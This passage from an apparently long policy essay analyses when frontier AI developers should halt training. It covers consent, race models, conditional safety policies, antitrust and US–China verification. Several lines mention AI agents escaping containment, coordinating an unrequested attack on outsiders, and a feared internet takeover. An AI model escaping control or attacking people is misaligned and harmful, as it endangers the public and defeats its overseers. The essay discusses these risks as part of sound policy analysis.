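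Ibo van de Poel gives several reasons why informed consent does not work for such experiments. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected. If each of them had to agree, any one person could veto a technology, however much it would help everyone else. And people cannot be informed of risks that are unknown. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had earlier proposed letting a representative group consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would bring back the veto, and that a majority decision is hardly informed consent.

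He instead derives 16 conditions from the principles behind the ethics of medical research. The table applies six of them to phase I trials and frontier AI training.

| Condition | Phase I trials | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop the experiment and are willing to | Several people and bodies can, including the FDA | Mainly the developer, though OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed some work |
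| Risks are contained as far as reasonably possible | Usually only the volunteers receive the drug | Developers isolate their tests, but agents have got out |
| The people exposed are informed | Consent form and discussion with staff | Public reports, some with important redactions |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Elected legislatures set the rules for trials | No US law requires approval before training |
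| The people exposed can withdraw | At any time | The public cannot |
| Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated | Often, though some injuries are permanent | Possible for a small security breach, impossible for extinction |

AI training does worse on every row, but it could improve considerably on all except the last two. Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist, so failing one does not automatically make an experiment wrong.

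He would probably be wary of the calculation about eight billion deaths. He warns that people who try to anticipate a technology's effects can fixate on dramatic but very unlikely scenarios and neglect more important problems. His example is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on Earth. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually and learn from experience. His warning is partly justified, since a security breach is far less serious than extinction. But grey goo remained a thought experiment, whereas AI agents have already coordinated an attack that nobody asked for. Gradual introduction also works only if the mistakes are small enough to learn from.

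### Approval by an elected government

Van de Poel's condition of democratic approval raises the question of whether an elected government can accept a risk for its citizens. Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argues that it can. People constantly impose small risks on others without asking, for instance by driving past pedestrians, and they could not live together if everyone could veto them. A community can reasonably claim a right to set the rules, which it exercises through elections and legislation. Steel concludes that researchers who follow the laws of a reasonably democratic state already have the community's permission and need not ask for it separately.

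On this view, an American AI company that obeys the law has the American public's permission, even though the law demands little. Steel's argument applies even if Congress has not yet made a specific decision about AI training, because legislators are free to regulate AI more strictly and have so far chosen not to.

The argument is also weaker for extinction risks, because Steel's examples are mostly risks that a community can survive and then respond to by changing its rules. After an extinction, no voters would be left to do so. If Segal and Wendler are right that there are limits to the risks individuals can authorise for themselves, it is hard to see how their representatives could authorise risks beyond those limits. A legislature also needs good information, and redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic can keep some of it from legislators.

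The other difficulty is that Congress represents only Americans, about 4 per cent of the people whom a global catastrophe would affect. Steel discusses research on communities whose government cannot speak for them, and compares these communities to unconscious patients with no relatives. Doctors may treat such a patient without permission if waiting would be harmful and almost anyone would want the treatment. By the same reasoning, researchers might test a cheap coating that keeps houses cool in such a community. But Steel thinks genuine doubt about whether a fair democratic process would approve the research counts strongly against doing it. People disagree deeply about whether to build more powerful AI, so a developer cannot assume that the rest of the world would consent.

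### What the public gains and loses

The public may also benefit enormously from AI, which changes the comparison with research on people who cannot consent, where the strictest limits apply to studies that offer participants no benefit. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown would also expose future patients to harm without their consent. Steel notes that sometimes every available choice endangers somebody, and a rule that gave everyone a veto would then forbid every choice.

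A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that delaying it by a year would cost 30 million lives. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than

30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

The threshold would be lower if it were based on years of life, because most people who die in a given year are old, and lower still if it included future generations. It would be higher if AI prevented more deaths. Assuming that AI would save so many lives is generous, and treatments take years to develop and test even after their discovery.

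The possible benefits are therefore a serious reason not to delay AI needlessly, but they do not justify every risk a developer chooses to take. A person should support a year's delay for safety work if they think it would lower the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent, but not if they put the whole risk at 0.1 per cent. People with such different estimates need a fair way to decide. The companies are badly placed to decide alone, since they make money from going ahead and most of the people exposed to the risk own no share in them. Amodei accepts part of this point, writing that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology and that pacing would allow more time for public debate.

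### Stricter halting or no next step

When developers can contain a hazard, the lack of consent is a reason for stricter stopping rules. Flight test teams work away from towns, challenge trials isolate their volunteers, and launch operators destroy rockets that stray, all without obtaining the consent of everyone nearby. AI developers could likewise isolate dangerous tests, stop when monitoring fails, and treat an attack on an outsider as seriously as a drug company treats the death of a volunteer. A legislature could make up for the missing consent by requiring these precautions and making developers compensate anyone they harm.

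Companies may be unable to compensate victims fully even for disasters that most people would survive. The internet takeover that Amodei fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few companies could pay for. A regulator would therefore have reason to demand proof of insurance or much stronger evidence of safety before a company takes the step that makes such damage possible.

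If a step in AI development could kill most of humanity, the lack of consent is a reason not to take it. No flight test or drug trial has ever justified exposing everyone to a risk of death, and the rules that protect bystanders from rockets would forbid it unless the risk were far lower than anyone could demonstrate. A power to halt afterwards might come too late to protect people. The developer should first have to show that the new model would lack the abilities needed for such a catastrophe. If the developer could not show this, the decision would have to come from public authorities who had seen the evidence and could speak for the people at risk. No existing body can speak for all of them.

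## Developers who continue while another stops

When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, the people in that trial are safer even if every other drug company carries on. Halting one AI developer may protect the public much less, because a rival could take the lead and reach the same dangerous capabilities a little later, with fewer precautions. The developer most willing to stop would then have lost its influence over what happened next.

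### How a race lowers precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. If the AI is unsafe, the disaster leaves every team with nothing.

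How much safety a team gives up depends partly on how much it minds losing, which the model calls enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, a team is equally happy for a rival to succeed. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams, skill ranges from 0 to μ, and nobody knows how skilled anyone is, each team chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Suppose μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the whole range of skill. Two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

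Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can be harmful. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a close competitor cuts precautions to stay ahead. But each team in the model chooses only once, so it cannot respond to its rivals. AI companies watch one another for years, so they could use the same information to match a rival's restraint.

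### A game with two developers

A smaller example shows when a developer gains by refusing to stop. Two developers reach a hold point, where each can stop or continue. A developer gains 100 by winning the market, and both lose 1,000 each if either causes a disaster.

| Choice | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 50% each | 1% | 50 − 10 = 40 each |
| One continues | 90% for that developer, 10% for the other | 3% | 90 − 30 = 60 for the one that continues; 10 − 30 = −20 for the one that holds |
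| Both continue | 50% each | 5% | 50 − 50 = 0 each |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival stops, a developer gets 60 by continuing and 40 by stopping. If its rival continues, it gets 0 by continuing and −20 by stopping. Each developer therefore continues regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 40 each if both had stopped.

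A penalty of more than 20 for continuing would make holding the better choice in both cases. If inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 80, which is most of the prize. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter companies competing for a market worth many billions.

The developers' own view of the danger can have the same effect as a penalty. Continuing raises a developer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, a gain worth 40, but it also raises the chance of disaster by two points. If developers count a disaster as a loss of more than 2,000, the added risk outweighs the gain. At 3,000, holding is better whatever the rival does. A developer that holds gets 20 instead of 0 if its rival holds, and −80 instead of −100 if its rival continues.

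Whether there is a race therefore depends on how likely developers think disaster is and how much of its cost would fall on them. A company that counts only the damage to its own business may put that cost below 2,000, while one that had to compensate every victim would put it much higher. Tripling the probabilities has the same effect as tripling the cost, so two companies facing the same hazard may choose differently because one thinks disaster is three times as likely.

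In a middle case, a developer wants to stop only if its rival does. Suppose the loss from a disaster is still 3,000, but the risk when both continue is 4 per cent instead of 5. Stopping is still better if the rival stops, with a payoff of 20 against 0, but continuing is now better if the rival continues, with −70 against −80. The developers don't need a penalty here, but each needs to be confident that the other will stop.

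*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they compete only up to a certain point, and then both stop. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to respond in time. They are certain to race until disaster if each thinks the other is likely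 enough to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection can also backfire when the firms trust each other only moderately, because each may then prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This gives developers a practical reason to disclose unreleased models, at least to an evaluator, and qualifies the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*.

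In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A company that loses its lead by halting might therefore be more tempted to cut corners on safety afterwards. Players in a laboratory game risk far less than an AI company does, so the result is only weak evidence of how executives would behave.

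### How far apart the developers are

How much a developer loses by halting depends on how close its competitors are. Amodei puts the leading American companies within a few months of one another. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not much further back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

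Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the frontier on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

These figures show how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. If an American company stopped, a Chinese one would not necessarily overtake it 93 days later, because followers learn partly from the leaders' models and might slow down once no new ones appeared. The leaders also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer than public scores suggest. But the gap limits how long American companies could stop before they lost most of their advantage, and a year would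 probably be too long.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to estimate what lost time would cost. In this economic model, a company's chance of winning the market is proportional to

e^(−0.075*T*)

where *T* is the number of months it takes to reach a very advanced level of AI. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. By the same formula, a company six weeks behind two equal rivals would still win 31 per cent of the time.

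Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose the figure of 0.075 to make the companies in the model race at an assumed speed, and did not measure it in the market. If customers are much less willing to switch suppliers than the formula implies, a six-week halt could harm a company far more. But if the figure is roughly right, short halts do little harm, and a developer that refuses to halt because of its rivals should be able to explain why a few weeks would matter so much.

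### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take competitors' behaviour into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

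In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In an October 2024 revision, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors continued, and committed to delaying development mainly when it was in the lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its delay of pretraining in November shows that it may still stop when it chooses to.

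Whether a second careless developer adds much risk depends on the hazard. If a rival has already released a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, terrorists can use that model, and a second one like it may make little difference. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, each poorly protected model adds another chance of disaster. In the two-developer game, the second developer to continue raises the risk from 3 to 5 per cent. A clause that relaxes safeguards against misuse is therefore easier to defend than one that relaxes precautions against loss of control.

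A conditional promise can also support restraint if competitors understand from it that the company will hold back as long as they do. For that, both sides must be able to check the condition. The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic leave each company to judge its rivals' safeguards, often from little more than what those rivals publish. A company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate how careless the others are. An evaluator working inside several companies could judge their safeguards more reliably.

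OpenAI has since called for limits that would apply to everyone. On 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and think competition should not be the only consideration. They describe three perspectives on AI development: commercial, national and human. From the commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. From the national perspective, countries want the most capable systems for their security.

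*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shared limits OpenAI proposes could loosen as people gained confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grew. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

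This goes further than the 2025 clause, since it describes a step that OpenAI would refuse to take even if the step never became safe. But in the same essay, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The commitment also leaves open who would decide that a model threatened human control. Until developers agree on how to measure that threat and who should measure it, each can promise to respect the limit while believing that its own next model falls below it.

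### Rivals in drug testing and the race to the Moon

Like AI developers, drug companies and aerospace programmes have rivals and cannot stop at leisure. Phase I trials also move to countries with lighter rules. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, an opinion piece by two doctors, reports the FDA's view that its own slow and duplicative process has helped push early-stage work to China and Australia. In Australia, a company can start many trials once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the national regulator, which does not review the data first.

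The FDA has responded to foreign competition by proposing a quicker route for some early-stage studies. The faster route may be safe, but a regulator that worries about losing trials to other countries has a reason to intervene less. Foreign competition can therefore weaken a regulator's power to halt trials, even in the field that AI reformers cite most often.

A clinical hold still serves its purpose, however, if the company moves the trial abroad. If the FDA blocks a trial in Boston and the company runs it in Melbourne, the volunteers in Boston are still safe. The company will also probably want to sell the drug in the United States, and the FDA accepts foreign trials as evidence only if they meet its standards of conduct and it can inspect them if necessary. A country with a large market could similarly refuse AI models trained elsewhere without proper safeguards. But this would not protect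 its citizens from a model that escaped, or that a foreign company used only internally.

NASA halted crewed flights during a race with the Soviet Union that both governments considered vital to national prestige. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their Apollo capsule. NASA did not fly another crew until Apollo 7, more than 20 months later, although the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon first. Engineers replaced the inward-opening hatch with one that the crew could open outwards in seconds, removed flammable materials and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. NASA also used the time to fly the Saturn V rocket without a crew. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

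NASA was lucky that its rival also stopped. After the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967, the Soviet Union flew no crews until October 1968. But nobody at NASA could have known this would happen in January 1967, so its decision to halt is still good evidence that an organisation in a race can stop for a long time and then win.

NASA's pause after the Apollo 1 fire is weaker evidence about AI. Another fire would have killed NASA's own astronauts and perhaps ended the programme, so the agency would have suffered much of the harm from carrying on. It also had three deaths and a burnt capsule as evidence of what was wrong. Most importantly, NASA could protect everyone it was responsible for by stopping its own flights, because a Soviet accident could not kill an American crew. An AI developer that stops may still be harmed by a rival's disaster.

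Competition also affected what NASA did after the halt. In 1968 it decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, although engines had failed on the rocket's previous flight. The main reason was that the lunar lander was late, but NASA was also under pressure from reports that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts around the Moon first. The flight succeeded. A developer that resumes work after a long halt may feel similar pressure to take a larger step than it had planned.

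### A rule for all American developers

The most direct remedy is a rule that stops every domestic developer at the same point. Gan's model compares such a rule with a halt by one company. When three companies race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a common rule on how much computing power they spend on research, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent. If only one follows the rule, the risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three do.

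A company in the race would accept another month's delay only if the delay removed 33 times as much hazard as would justify it under a common rule. This is partly because the company bears only a share of the danger it creates, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and can take the market from its rivals.

The 75 per cent is an assumption, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the model starts from 25 per cent instead, a common rule reduces the risk to about 4 per cent. The advantage of acting together is then smaller in absolute terms but still large. The model also assumes that time spent on safety research makes later systems safer. If that research made little progress, a common halt would achieve much less.

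Common safety standards alone may not slow a race. Gan points out that the White House Accord sets no limit on the speed of development. Even if its audits led all three companies to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the companies would put more of the rest into making models more capable.

Companies could try to agree among themselves to limit the pace of development. At a company meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But competitors that agree to hold back products can break US antitrust law, which is meant to stop them from limiting supply at their customers' expense. In his September essay, Amodei calls some useful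 forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they would need government support.

A safety motive would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition and the engineers could not override that choice. AI companies that agreed not to train larger models because competition made them dangerous would risk a similar ruling.

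Antitrust law leaves more room for joint research and standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying projects instead of condemning them automatically. An agreement on how to test an AI model would be much easier to defend than one on when to release it. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the paper's model does not prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

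Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statutory limit is not conspiring with its competitors. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. Congress could impose the limit, as some of the bills before it might, or exempt a supervised agreement from antitrust law. The exemption would require an official to check that the companies were discussing safety and not dividing up the market. Either option would make the domestic race a problem that people can fix, but neither would bind a developer in China.

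### China and verification

Amodei's third step towards pacing AI is an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, with verification. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have only begun to talk. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which the November essay welcomes. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

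Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a limit on training, so inspectors have no commitment to verify yet. A hotline between the two governments could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese network. It might also give each government evidence that the other has had serious incidents, which could persuade both that a disaster would do more harm than they had assumed.

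The race makes an agreement harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race discourages the United States and China from cooperating on essential safety research and encourages secrecy. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while keeping US controls on exports to China. These aims are compatible, since a lead gives American companies more time to slow down. But Chinese officials could suspect that the United States wants a pause mainly to preserve its lead.

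Rivals can verify an agreement without trusting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and their counterparts lived next to a plant in Utah. Both teams monitored what left the gates without needing to study the missiles' designs. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count its chips and measure its electricity use without seeing a model's weights.

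That would confirm the size of a data centre but not how it was being used. Developers can use the same chips to serve customers, run safety experiments or carry out a forbidden training run, so inspectors would need records of the work to tell which. Smaller runs would be harder to find, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computation than California's threshold. Verification would therefore work best for a limit on the largest data centres and worst for research on better training methods, which a halt must also cover to gain much time.

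Inspectors would have to find a violation before it gave the violator a decisive lead, but they would not have to catch everything. The penalty would also have to outweigh what the violator expected to gain. Governments that considered the risk very high would have less reason to cheat. In the version of the game in which a disaster means a loss of 3,000, each side holds even without an agreement. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore reduce the need for verification, although a government that dismissed the evidence would still need watching.

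### Halting alone

Without a common rule, each developer has to decide for itself whether to halt. Amodei's case for setting an example rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies can adopt published safety methods and good practices attract employees. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

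It is plausible that rivals would copy practices that cost little compared with the engineers they attract. A long halt costs much more, and there is little evidence that rivals would copy one. OpenAI published its essay on limits a few hours after Anthropic's announcement, but it was probably not responding to the announcement alone, because it had already paused some of its own training twice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

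Gan's model gives some support to halting alone. When one company cuts its research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce the share of their computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent. But Gan notes that the response depends on the size of the prize, and that if the prize is small enough, rivals may speed up slightly when one company cuts its research a little.

The two-developer game also shows why a halt can help the public even if the rival ignores it. When one developer stops, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent instead of 5. That developer is worse off by 20, but people outside the industry care much more about avoiding disaster than about who wins the market.

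The case against halting alone is strongest if the developer that stops is also the one restraining the others. Suppose a careful company's lead keeps its rival's practices acceptable, and the rival would run a 6 per cent risk without that influence. The halt would then raise the risk from 5 to 6 per cent. Amodei makes a similar claim when he says that a company's example is more effective when it is in the lead. He also acknowledges that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, so in that respect a halt would lower the risk. Nobody has measured either effect, and companies have an interest in believing that the world is safer when they lead.

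Outsiders have equally good reason to question a leader who asks everyone to slow down. 罗亦丹 (2026), in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, points out that the companies calling for a slowdown are the ones moving fastest. But the same article reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing beyond 2026 because of unfinished safety work. A company that gives up something valuable before its competitors agree to anything is more believable than one that only asks for a common limit.

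A company several months ahead can stop for six weeks and keep its lead, so the argument that stopping lets less careful rivals get ahead hardly applies. That argument may be decisive against a year-long halt unless others join. A developer could therefore begin with a short halt and offer to extend it if its rivals stop too. It would need to say exactly what it had stopped and let an outside evaluator confirm this, because rivals need that information to match the halt.
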